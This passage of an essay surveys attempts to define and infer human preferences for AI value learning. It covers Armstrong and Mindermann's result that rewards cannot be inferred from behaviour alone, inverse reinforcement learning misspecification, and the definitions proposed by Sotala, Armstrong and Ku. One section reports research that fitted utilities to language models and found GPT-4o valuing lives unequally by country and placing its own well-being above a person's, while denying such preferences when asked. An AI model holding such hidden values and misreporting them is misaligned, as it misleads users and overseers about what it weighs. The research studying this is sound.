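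The obvious explanation is that she wanted to win and didn't see the knight. But a perfect player whose goal was to make that move would have done the same. Any behaviour can be explained this way. For any policy $\pi$, we can define a reward function $R_\pi$ that gives 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for every other action. The policy maximises $R_\pi$ by construction. So if we defined preference as whatever a being's behaviour maximises, everyone, and even a falling stone, would count as preferring to do exactly what they do.

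Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this observation into a general result. They split an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with Ruth's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$, that is, if an agent with that planner and reward would do exactly what she does in every situation.

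Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with Ruth's policy $\pi$, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore its input and always output $\pi$. They then pick out three planner-reward pairs, which they call degenerate, that are compatible with any policy and would be useless as accounts of what someone wants. In the first, Ruth is perfectly rational and her reward is $R_\pi$. In the second, she is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the action with the lowest reward, and her reward is $-R_\pi$. In the third, her planner outputs her actual moves whatever the reward, and the reward is zero.

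Reversing both the reward and the planner in the sensible explanation gives another explanation that fits the same choices. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that flips the sign of the reward before using it, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R)$. If "wants to win, overlooks knights" fits Ruth's play, then so does "wants to lose, but chooses moves as if she wanted to win and overlooked knights".

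| Explanation | What Ruth wants | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| She overlooked the knight | To win | Point out the knight |
| She is perfectly rational | To make exactly the moves she makes | Leave her alone |
| She is perfectly anti-rational | To make any moves except those | Stop her from making them |
| Her moves don't depend on her goals | Nothing | Anything, since it makes no difference |
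| She has the mirror-image planner | To lose | Help her lose |

Watching more games would not help the robot choose among the five explanations, because all five predict Ruth's moves perfectly in every possible game. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the person's entire policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. More games could help settle an ordinary doubt, such as whether Ruth was letting her grandson win, but only if the robot has assumed she plays competently when she is trying.

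If the robot can't rule out any reward function, it can't choose a safe policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier proof that, whatever policy a robot follows, under some reward function it loses at least half the most that any policy could lose under any reward function.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem when several theories fit the same data, and they usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for short descriptions doesn't eliminate the degenerate pairs or the explanation with the mirror-image planner, even though that explanation sounds contrived.

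Any compatible pair contains enough information to reconstruct the policy, because one only has to apply the planner to the reward. So the shortest description of Ruth's policy can't be much longer than the shortest description of any compatible pair. In the other direction, a few lines of code turn a description of the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. Writing $K$ for description length and $c$ for a small constant that covers both steps,

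$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\text{any compatible pair}) + c.$$

The degenerate pairs are therefore always about as short as the shortest explanation. The mirror image of the sensible pair is also about as short as the sensible pair, since changing two signs turns one into the other.

As an invented example, suppose the shortest program that plays exactly as Ruth does is 1,000,000 bits long. A degenerate pair might then take 1,000,200 bits. The sensible pair can't take much less than 1,000,000, and it takes more if it contains information about her that her moves don't, such as which of her odd moves were mistakes and how serious each was. If that information adds 100,000 bits, a rule that favours short explanations will choose one of the degenerate pairs by a very large margin.

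"She wants to win" compresses her play well, but it doesn't make the explanation shorter, because the shortest program for her policy can already use that compression. That program may well contain something like a goal of winning and a weak search for good moves. The degenerate pair keeps the whole program and adds a different claim about what she wants. I think this leaves some hope for a definition based on the program's internal structure instead of only on total length, although it would need a rule for recognising which part is the goal.

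Two parts of the argument are weaker than the rest. First, description length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by considering only languages in which operations such as changing a sign are short. Second, they conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. They support this with evidence that judging people's rationality takes a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of each effect. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when someone argues with them.

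Even without the conjecture, simplicity couldn't distinguish the sensible pair from the alternatives, because nothing in the proof makes that pair shorter by more than a small constant.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Even if the robot somehow knew Ruth's planner, it couldn't always work out her reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identified which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds.

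One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds rewards that cancel out over time. Suppose Ruth often walks from her armchair through the kitchen to the garden, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the garden. Now add a reward of 4,500 for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 5,000 for leaving it. With a discount rate of 0.9, a penalty of 5,000 one step later counts as 4,500 now, so the two cancel. (If she stays longer, a penalty of 500 for each extra step keeps the total at zero.) In general, for any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each state, the change is

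$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In the example, $\Phi$ is 5,000 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. Ruth would behave in the same way under both reward functions.

Chance creates another ambiguity. Suppose the bakery sells a surprise bag that contains rye half the time and white half the time. The bag is worth 1 on average whether Ruth's reward is 1 for either loaf or 2 for rye and 0 for white. If she only chooses between the bag and going home, her choices can't show which rewards are right.

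These ambiguities do no harm as long as the robot acts in the circumstances in which it learned, because every reward function that fits leads to the same behaviour. But suppose the bakery starts putting white in nine bags out of ten, and going home is worth 0.5. The bag is still worth 1 if Ruth likes the loaves equally, but only 0.2 if she cares only about rye. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the probabilities differ between learning and use, maximising the learned reward may lead to practically any behaviour. The result assumes that rewards can depend on what happens after an action, as they do here. It matters a great deal for value learning because people hope to use AI systems in situations nobody has yet encountered.

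The analysis also shows that a perfect chooser reveals less than one who makes certain kinds of mistakes. Optimal behaviour shows only which actions are best. Under Boltzmann rationality with a known $\beta$, the observer can infer how much reward an error loses from how often it occurs, and so can rule out every reward function except those that differ from the true one only in the two ways just described. An observer who misunderstands how Ruth makes mistakes will draw false conclusions about her preferences.

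### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No realistic model of human planning will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how far a person's real planner can differ from the assumed one before the inferred reward is wrong. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, there is no room for error. If the observer instead assumes Boltzmann rationality, the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies as long as the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones. Ruth doesn't meet the second condition with knights, because in those positions she is most likely to make the losing move.

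A learner may also need to rank suboptimal policies correctly, for example because it can't find the best policy and has to settle for a good one. To do this, it can be wrong about $\beta$ but must be right about everything else in the Boltzmann model.

In these results, any difference counts as an error, however small. To measure the size of the errors, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, used a distance between reward functions that is 0 when they rank all policies alike and never exceeds 1. They found that even the slightest mistake about the discount rate, or about the transition function, which represents how the world responds to actions, can produce an error of about 0.5. At that distance, the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

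In the kitchen example, suppose the robot assumes a discount rate of 0.9 and settles on the reward function with 4,500 for entering the kitchen and −5,000 for leaving. If it later plans for Ruth with her true rate of 0.95, the penalty for leaving is discounted to 4,750 and no longer cancels the reward for entering. Each trip through the kitchen now seems to be worth −250 to her, while the garden is worth 1, so the robot will try very hard to keep her out of the kitchen.

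Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter just as much. One person might pick rye bread 50.1 per cent of the time and another 49.9 per cent, and on the Boltzmann model their preferences would be opposite. Neither cares much, so a wrong guess would do them little harm. The danger is greater if an optimiser treats a weak preference as the only thing someone wants and pursues it at the expense of everything else.

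*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the findings about discount rates and transitions should hold for most models of behaviour. These are worst-case results, so they show that the method can't guarantee a good answer, not that it usually gives a bad one. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward. A learner that considered only modest rewards would not have concluded that Ruth had such extreme feelings about her kitchen, but it would also misjudge someone who really did have such feelings about a room.

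### Assumptions that could fill the gap

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Ruth's grandson would easily see that she had blundered. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because each concerns what should count as a preference or a mistake. They hope that a few simple ones will be enough.

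An engineer might have the robot assume that people who groan straight after an action have probably made a mistake. If Ruth groans as the knight takes her queen, this counts against the explanation that she is perfectly rational. Without the assumption, the robot could treat the groan as one more thing she wanted to do. Other researchers have written particular biases into their models, such as short-sighted planning or putting too much weight on immediate rewards. This works for the biases they include, but Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone could remove every error from a model of human behaviour, except perhaps in narrow areas.

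Another approach, which Rohin Shah and others tried in 2019, is to learn the biases from data. Their system represents the planner as a model with many adjustable parameters. One version starts with a planner close to Boltzmann rationality and adjusts it to fit someone who is systematically irrational. The other learns the planner from tasks in which the researchers supply the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call the work a promising first attempt. It is consistent with their theorem because both versions assume something about the planner or the reward.

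For example, the robot could learn how Ruth plays from tournament games in which she was certainly trying to win. It would discover her trouble with knights and interpret the lost queen correctly. But somebody has to tell it that she was trying to win those games, and it has to assume that she plans the same way against her grandson. These are reasonable assumptions about chess. It is much less clear which parts of a person's life could serve the same purpose as the tournament if the aim is to learn everything she cares about.

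A third reply is to require competence, so that an agent has a preference only if it is reasonably good at satisfying it. This eliminates the perfectly anti-rational Ruth, who always does what she values least, and the indifferent Ruth, whose zero reward gives her nothing to be good at. It doesn't eliminate the Ruth who wants to do exactly what she does, because she always succeeds. To eliminate her, the definition also has to penalise long reward functions. Her reward function, $R_\pi$, is about as long as her whole policy, while the rules for winning at chess are short. Vanessa Kosoy's formula for finding an agent's goal combines competence and simplicity in roughly this way.

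Judging the length of the reward separately avoids the earlier argument, which concerned the total length of planner and reward. However, the definition then favours simple goals that people pursue well over complicated ones that they pursue badly. A smoker who has failed to quit for thirty years is very competent at obtaining cigarettes, so the definition favours smoking over quitting as his goal. But failing to achieve an achievable goal doesn't mean that one wanted to fail, as Armstrong and Mindermann say of revealed preference in economics.

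### Utility functions fitted to language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions about what they would choose, so researchers can fit utility functions to them in far more detail than to any person. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for 23 models, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes that ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They presented every pair in both orders and, in most experiments, asked each question ten times. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select the pairs whose answers looked most informative.

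The models didn't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = N\!\left(\frac{\mu(x) - \mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \sigma^2(y)}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ has a mean of 1 and $y$ a mean of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers chose the means and variances that best fitted some of the answers, then tested them on others.

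Utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better, and those choices formed fewer cycles like Ruth's with tea, coffee and cocoa. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25 per cent for random answers. The utility that larger models assigned to a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its possible results, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in the models.

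Some of the values were disturbing. In GPT-4o's fitted utilities, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States, and the model's own well-being was worth more than a middle-class American's. When asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's population to another's.

Critics have since objected that choices like these shift with the format of the question. Mazeika and colleagues had already tested some changes of format. In GPT-4o and its smaller version, the fitted utilities stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded the question, or relabeled the options. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. But every variation still forced the model to choose one of two outcomes, so the tests can't show what it would do if it could call two lives equally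 valuable. The denials suggest that this option might make a difference.

The order of the options did affect some answers. When GPT-4o had to choose between 3,000 dollars and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always took 10,000 dollars over the car, and always took the car over 1,000 dollars. Mazeika and colleagues interpret answering "A" in both orders as the model expressing indifference, and they count it as a 50–50 preference. This makes the utilities predict other answers considerably better.

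Their interpretation is plausible, particularly since the answers change sensibly with the amount of money, but it is an assumption about the planner. The answers would fit equally well if the model had a weak preference for the letter A that only a large enough difference in value could outweigh. A researcher who averages over both orders will report the same result for a model that values lives equally and a model that prefers the letter A.

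Answers to forced choices are also statements about hypothetical outcomes, and a model may act differently when given a task. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the fitting with seven newer models on religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predict an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and topic. But the paper also reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour, so a ranking that predicts nearly all of a model's answers may not predict well what the model will work for.

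## Preference as a state of the mind

Someone who only watches Ruth can't tell her goals from her mistakes, because many combinations of a reward and a planner fit everything she does. Facts about her brain might distinguish them. If her brain represents winning at chess as good, she wants to win, however badly she plays. A definition based on this idea has to specify what it means for a brain to represent something as good, precisely enough for a machine to find that representation.

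The problem also arises outside chess. Ruth's neighbour Martin smokes twenty cigarettes a day, enjoys a few of them, and wishes he could stop wanting to smoke. His purchases suggest a strong preference for smoking. Whether a robot working for him should fetch his cigarettes or help him do without depends on which of his mental states count as his preference.

### What choices leave out

Economists treat a preference as a black box that takes in the state of a person and of the world and returns a choice. Sotala grants that this approach has served economics well, but he thinks it defines human values poorly, for reasons more serious than the well-known inconsistency of people's choices.

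One reason to define preference as a state of the mind comes from an experiment called Less Is More. A child sees a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and receives the tray she does not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats, and so get two, even though they understand the rule. An observer who took this as a revealed preference would conclude that they prefer two treats to five. The experimenters didn't report how the children reacted, but Sotala presumes that the children were not happy and would not have liked this account of their preferences.

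Choices also don't distinguish wanting from liking. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that the two depend on distinct brain processes, so an intervention can suppress one and leave the other intact. A smoker may crave the fifteenth cigarette of the day as much as the first but enjoy it much less. Sotala thinks that behaviour we both want and like should matter more than behaviour we only want.

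Finally, a bare ranking is of little use in new situations. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the air a public highway, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. According to Sotala, the natural explanation is that the change took little from landowners and made a new kind of travel possible. An observer who knew that landowners preferred unlimited rights to limited ones, but not why, could not have reached that judgement.

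### Feelings attached to concepts

Sotala builds his own definition on a distinction from reinforcement learning. Reward is what an agent receives at a given moment. The value of a state $s$ is the discounted sum of rewards, $G$, that the agent can expect from there onwards under its policy $\pi$:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, G \mid s \,\right].$$

Suppose Martin always smokes after his morning coffee, the cigarette gives him a reward of 10, and the coffee gives him nothing. With a discount rate of 0.9, sitting down with the coffee has a value of 9, and filling the kettle has a value of 8.1. Filling the kettle has value because it reliably leads to the cigarette, even though it gives him no reward itself. An agent that learns these values can choose well at each step without planning the whole morning.

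To learn efficiently, an agent should also treat states with similar values as similar. Sotala cites a DeepMind system that learned to play 49 Atari games. In its internal representation of Space Invaders, screens with similar values lay close together, even when they looked quite different. He expects human concepts to work the same way, with people grouping situations partly by what they lead to, so that the resulting concepts carry some of the situations' value.

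He therefore defines human values as concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has been rewarded, so that she comes to value them for their own sake. He suggests that the brain stores at least part of its value function as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a concept. Concepts that keep their appeal after the original reward has gone are intrinsic values, while those that lose it were only means. If Martin gives up smoking and still loves the ritual of the kettle, the ritual has become an intrinsic value.

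The definition needs an account of where rewards come from. Animals can't observe how many descendants they will leave, so evolution can't reward them for that directly. Instead, it favours animals whose reward functions tend to produce descendants. Singh and others simulated this in 2009 with agents that could do nothing useful for the first half of their lives. The most successful reward function rewarded them for learning simple skills that they would need later. Curiosity and play could be rewarding in themselves for the same reason. Sotala adds emotions and moral intuitions to the list of rewards, but doesn't claim the list is complete.

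The best evidence for the role of feelings is that they change in the ways a value function should. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when they lack salt they want it and like it, and they start wanting it before they have tasted it in that condition. A person who fears snakes may refuse a trip to the zoo, then grow anxious about any occasion where someone might suggest the zoo. The fear spreads backwards from the snake, much as value spreads backwards from the cigarette to the kettle. These findings make it plausible that feelings encode expected reward, but they don't show whether expected reward is what people mean by their values.

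A value learner built on this definition would first find out what a person's brain treats as rewarding. It would then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. It would also apply the map to its own conduct. For example, it must not rewire her brain to make her easy to please if that goes against her values.

For Martin, the map would show pleasant feelings around the cigarette with coffee and unpleasant ones around being a smoker. Sotala models an addict's wish to quit this way. He also tentatively counts liking and mostly disregards wanting, which excludes the cigarettes Martin craves but doesn't enjoy. But he concedes that his framework doesn't fully explain why people act against wishes like the addict's. He expects the framework would need to include separate parts of the mind that pursue short-term and long-term reward.

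Another difficulty is that feelings attach to concepts, and one outcome can fall under several. Martin likes the thought of "being free of cigarettes" and dislikes the thought of "never having another one", but these describe the same future, and a ranking of outcomes has to give that future one number. Sotala accepts that people's values may not produce a consistent ranking, and hopes the value learner could predict how the person would settle each contradiction.

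### Comparisons inside a mental model

In 2019 Armstrong proposed a definition meant to escape the theorem he had proved with Mindermann. It starts from small comparisons that people make in their heads. When Martin thinks "I'd rather be able to climb the stairs without stopping", he pictures two situations that differ only in this respect. Armstrong calls this a partial preference. It exists in a mental model that covers only a few features of the world.

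The theorem doesn't apply because it concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour, and a mental model is part of the brain's internal workings. A drawback is that two people who would behave identically in every possible situation could have different preferences. Armstrong acknowledges that no natural fact requires anyone to identify preferences with these comparisons. He chooses this definition and asks readers to judge it by its results.

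The machine first has to recognise the comparisons, which means working out what the parts of a mental model refer to. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong proposes an empirical test, in which a pattern in Martin's brain stands for stairs if it reliably predicts whether there are stairs in front of him. The method could go wrong if the machine were free to pick very complicated patterns, since some complicated pattern will match almost anything by chance.

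Martin has only a few comparisons in mind at any moment, far too few to rank all possible futures. So Armstrong also includes the comparisons Martin would make if someone asked him a short question, such as whether he would smoke if cigarettes were harmless. A long conversation could create new preferences, particularly if the questioner stood to gain from certain answers, so the questions must be brief and change him very little. Armstrong calls these questions one-step hypotheticals.

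Each comparison also has a weight, which reflects how strongly Martin feels about it. Answers about very strange situations get less weight, because his concepts may not apply there. The machine groups similar comparisons and extends each group to cover all possible worlds. A fear of being robbed in a particular alley, for example, becomes a general aversion to violence and theft. Armstrong thinks ordinary machine learning could do most of this. One reader disagreed strongly, citing someone who values pleasant conscious experience. To extend that preference to all worlds, the machine would have to know which physical systems are conscious, which no clustering algorithm can determine. Armstrong agreed that present methods can't do this and recast the difficulty as a symbol grounding problem, which is no easier to solve.

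Martin's wish to stop wanting cigarettes is a meta-preference, a preference about his preferences. Armstrong has the machine combine the meta-preferences first and use the result to raise or lower the weights of the ordinary preferences. A simple way to write this is

$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\,(1 + m_i)\,u_i(x),$$

where $u_i$ is one of the extended preferences, $w_i$ is its weight, and $m_i$ is the adjustment that the meta-preferences make to it. Suppose Martin has three relevant preferences, each giving 1 to the future it favours and 0 to the other, and his meta-preference halves the weight of the craving.

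| Preference | Original weight | Adjusted weight | Future it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the craving | 6 | 3 | Smoking |
| Breathe easily | 3 | 3 | Quitting |
| Save the money | 1 | 1 | Quitting |

With the original weights, smoking scores 6 and quitting scores 4. After the adjustment, smoking scores 3 and quitting still scores 4, so quitting ranks higher in the utility function. If a milder wish had reduced the craving's weight by only a fifth, smoking would still have ranked higher, by 4.8 to 4. Armstrong intends this, since he doesn't want a vague aspiration to overrule a strong love or need just because it is an opinion about that love or need.

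The example also shows how much depends on the weights. Martin's robot would fetch the cigarettes if the adjustment were less than a third and withhold them if it were more. The size of the adjustment isn't labeled in Martin's brain or in a scan of it, and a different way of measuring intensity could reverse the result. Armstrong hopes that most reasonable ways of combining preferences would at least avoid disasters, since a preference such as "don't kill everyone" is strong enough to prevail under any of them.

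Armstrong treats two further kinds of preference separately. The first concerns who a person is rather than how the world goes. Someone may want to understand black holes herself, for example, and would not be satisfied if only other people did. Armstrong thinks such preferences are fragile, and considers combining them by a rule that gives the most influence to whichever is worst satisfied, so that a gain in one can't easily make up for a loss in another. The second kind concerns the procedure itself. A philosopher might want simple principles to count for more, and the machine can adjust its weighting to respect this.

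The machine corrects for a person's factual mistakes but not for bad character. If Martin wants to marry someone only because he wrongly believes it would make him happy and respected, the machine keeps his preferences for happiness and respect and steers him away from the marriage. But if he is cruel, the resulting utility function reflects his cruelty.

### The decision algorithm that a brain runs

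June Ku came to the problem from academic philosophy and wrote her answer as a computer program called MetaEthical.AI. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), she supposes that an AI has unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. The program takes this model as input and produces a goal for the AI. Like other supporters of the strategy, she defines preference instead of listing human values because of the values' hidden complexity.

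The program first has to find beliefs and desires in a brain that the model describes only as causes and effects. It searches for the decision algorithm that the brain runs, meaning an abstract procedure with credences, preferences and choices. A pocket calculator runs addition because there are two ways to get from the keys 2 and 3 to the number 5. One can let the electricity flow and read the display, or translate the keys into numbers and add them. Ku requires the same agreement between a brain and its algorithm. If $T$ is the brain's physical change from one state to the next, $D$ is one step of the algorithm, and $f$ translates brain states into states of the algorithm, then

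$$f(T(b)) = D(f(b))$$

for every brain state $b$.

Many algorithms could meet this condition, so Ku adds further conditions in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. The right algorithm should compress the brain's behaviour well and explain as much of it as possible. It should also make the person's beliefs consistent with the laws of probability, and her choices good means to her ends, as far as the brain allows. Philosophers call these last two requirements charity.

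These conditions deal with the rival explanations of Ruth's chess much as requiring competence and short goals would. Charity counts against the explanation that she wants to lose, and compression counts against the explanation that she wants exactly the moves she makes. Ku's definition also depends on brain states, so the second explanation would require Ruth's brain to have states that correspond to that long list of moves. Ku's conditions therefore probably exclude the degenerate explanations, although this is a plausibility argument and the result it answers is a theorem.

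The program then works out what the algorithm's symbols mean. The simplest ones refer to the brain's own sensations. Others combine these using logic and causation, so a thought can refer to a cigarette as "whatever causes this taste".

So far this would only describe Martin as he is, with his craving. Ku's main idea is that brains also make higher-order decisions, about what to value or how to decide, and apply standards when they do. Martin's rational utility function is the one his decision algorithm would reach if it met those standards better, without unrelated distortions. To calculate it, the program simulates all the ways he might continue and combines the utility functions he would end up with. A continuation counts for more if it satisfies his standards, keeps him recognisably himself, and is likely.

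Suppose, for illustration, that these three factors are numbers between 0 and 1 and that the program multiplies them.

| How Martin continues | Meets his standards | Remains himself | Likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He thinks it over and stops valuing cigarettes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.162 |
| He carries on because his friends smoke | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.112 |
| A hypnotist removes every craving he has | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.006 |

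The Martin who stops counts for most, even though he will probably carry on.

Ku defines a distortion as any change in what someone values that doesn't come from satisfying their own higher-order standards. Her examples are noise, biases and mere associations. A reader objected that one person's bias may be another's taste, and that distortions are much of what makes people unique. Ku answered that standards can take a person's present state into account, and that she doesn't expect all agents to share them.

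The objection is more serious when Ku's program is compared with Sotala's theory, in which values form by association. If Martin comes to love a piece of music because it was playing when he met his wife, Sotala would call that love a value like any other. Ku's program would discount it because none of Martin's standards produced the change, unless he has a standard in favour of keeping attachments he forms by chance. Most people probably have something like that standard, but the program would have to find it in their brains.

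### Where the definitions disagree

Ruth's robot could read her old letters aloud in her late husband's voice, reconstructed from recordings, but she has never considered this. On Sotala's definition, the robot would simulate her living with the voice, estimate the reward, and infer how she would come to feel about it. On its own, this method would also lead the robot to recommend heroin to people who have never tried it. Sotala guards against this by also letting a person's existing values guide the simulation. That works for heroin because most people already have strong feelings about addiction, but Ruth has no feelings yet about the voice that could guide the simulation.

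Armstrong would rely on Ruth's answer to a short question, but her answer could depend on the wording. She might say yes to hearing her husband again and no to having a machine imitate him. A reader objected that he has no mental model of tea or coffee until somebody asks, and then makes one up, perhaps a large coffee and a small tea. Armstrong replied that general tastes and meta-preferences about how to handle new choices could still determine an answer. This is convincing for the drinks, but the low weight he gives to unfamiliar situations seems a better reply for the voice, because it leaves Ruth with a faint preference or none, which may be accurate. Ku's program considers how a brain would respond to every possible input, so it always produces an answer, but that answer depends heavily on how the program weights Ruth's possible futures.

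Another difficulty arises when two mental models of the same choice conflict. When Ruth pictures falling on the stairs, she wants to move to a care home. When she pictures strangers emptying her kitchen, she wants to stay. Sotala borrows the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of moral reasoning, in which people go back and forth between such pictures until one side feels right. A value learner could predict which side Ruth would settle on. But Sotala notes that the losing intuition may then weaken, which could affect her next dilemma, so what she ends up valuing may depend on the order in which she considers her dilemmas. He sees this as an opportunity, because a value learner might nudge people towards values that are easier to fulfil, provided their present values allowed it.

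Armstrong adds the two preferences together and expects compromises to result. A stairlift, for instance, would satisfy most of both of Ruth's preferences. His own example is an altruist with murderous urges, who might combine charity work with violent video games. Ku would let Ruth's higher-order standards decide, and where these leave several outcomes open, her program looks for a middle position among the possible Ruths. A commenter pointed out that the original version of this procedure only ranked outcomes, so it couldn't compare a middling outcome with an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and said that the rankings would have to cover gambles, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

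The definitions differ most clearly on habits that a person doesn't endorse. Martin often finds a lit cigarette in his hand and can't remember lighting it. Sotala's emphasis on liking excludes this habit if Martin gets no pleasure from it. If he does, the pleasure counts, and his regret has to outweigh it. Armstrong's definition excludes pure reflexes because they involve no comparison between imagined situations. He likens them to the reflexes of newly hatched turtles, which crawl towards the light because the sea used to be brighter than the land. But many habits are not pure reflexes, and an unconscious expectation of relief might count as a mental model. Armstrong allows for unconscious preferences but finds some of them awkward. For example, a passenger may wish to lose his fear of flying, while somebody on a roller coaster doesn't want the ride to feel perfectly safe.

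Ku gives habit the least weight. In the discussion under *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), she wrote that conscious desires and first-order views don't matter that much unless the standards we use in reflection endorse them. Martin would say the same about his cigarettes. The view is less attractive for Ruth's letters and her open windows, which she simply likes. A person shouldn't lose such things just because she has never asked herself whether she ought to like them, and Ku's definition protects them only if that person's standards approve of ordinary likings by default.

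### What a working version would need

Ku's definition is the most formal of the three and the furthest from use. She wrote it in setlX, a programming language based on set theory, so that a compiler would expose vague steps. She says that only the part that measures description length is uncomputable in principle, and that an approximation could replace it. The rest would take an absurd amount of computing. No existing machine can run the full program, which is written for an infinitely powerful computer, so in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* she reports automated tests for about 42 per cent of the procedures, generally the easier ones. The program also needs a complete causal model of a brain, which neuroscience can't supply for any human. Ku expects a real system to estimate preferences from ordinary data about people, but argues that it would still need an accurate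 concept of what it is estimating.

Armstrong's proposal is detailed and partly formal, and he wanted others to make it rigorous and turn it into code. He put the chance that this route would lead to a safe AI at 10 per cent or a little more. He saw many gaps in the implementation but no large ones in the concepts, though he added that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference could have said the same of their plan to develop AI over a summer. He needs neuroscience to provide a way to recognise mental models and measure how strongly people feel about them. Future brain scanners might do this directly. Until then, a machine could use what people say when they are likely to be honest as evidence about the models.

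One critic pointed out that the plan is circular, because a machine able to read millions of comparisons out of living brains would already be very powerful before it had learned what people want. He would rather have a system learn ordinary human norms from books, which is less risky but gives up on finding out what is in any particular person's mind.

Sotala gives no formula for turning feelings into a ranking, and says that his framework is too unspecific to make new predictions. Researchers would need to define a source of reward in a way that a machine could apply to a brain. They would also need to know how many reinforcement-learning systems the brain has, because neuroscientists have proposed several, and these may assign different values to the same thing. Still, his definition may be the easiest to begin testing, because researchers can record everything that happens inside an artificial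 agent. The study of the Atari player was an early example of interpretability, the attempt to learn what the internal states of a trained system represent. If researchers cannot find a value function attached to concepts in an agent that certainly learned one, they are unlikely to find one in Martin.

Interpretability also matters because a finished utility function has to refer to things in the AI's own model of the world. Even if scientists knew which pattern in Ruth's brain stands for her letters, they would still have to find the corresponding pattern in the machine. A reader described this to Armstrong as a second symbol grounding problem, and asked whether solving both would make the partial preferences unnecessary, since designers could then point the machine at what "human values" means to people. But people disagree about what that phrase means, so designers would still need something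 to serve as a definition.

### Constructed or discovered

In Armstrong's method, the machine constructs a utility function from a person's preferences, which are contradictory, changeable and often undefined. He says openly that this involves a number of somewhat arbitrary choices, and he doesn't claim that the result is the person's true utility function. He thinks it would be dangerous to build a machine on the assumption that a unique correct answer exists. Moral realists may believe that one does, but he says none of them has an effective method for finding it. He chose a utility function as the end product because utility functions tend to remain stable when an agent modifies itself, not because he thinks people have them.

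This changes what it means for a value learner to be right. A thermometer can be wrong because the temperature exists whether or not anyone measures it. If Martin's utility function exists only as the output of a procedure, a machine can be wrong about his craving, his lungs or his answers to questions, but once it has these right and follows the procedure, no further fact about what he really prefers could show that the result is mistaken. One of Armstrong's readers drew this conclusion and found it liberating, though he worried about having to tell the public that an AI will not learn their actual preferences because they have none. Armstrong suggested saying more gently that people have no consistent preferences and the AI will look for a good approximation. That wording brings back the problem because it implies that there is something for the AI to approximate.

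People can still criticise the utility function that the procedure produces. Armstrong keeps some judgements outside the procedure for this purpose, such as the fear that a world might look wonderful by every measure but actually be terrible. Designers could check the finished utility function against these judgements before letting a machine act on it.

Ku thinks preferences are real. In her view, a physical state is a desire if it plays the right role in the brain's computation, just as a certain arrangement of transistors really is an adding circuit. A commenter under her talk asked what determines that role. A thermostat's metal spring opens and closes a switch, but nobody can tell whether the thermostat aims to warm or cool the room without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replied that simple systems refer only to their own sensations, but that brains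 can be described as referring to the outside world because they reason about causes, and such descriptions therefore explain their behaviour better.

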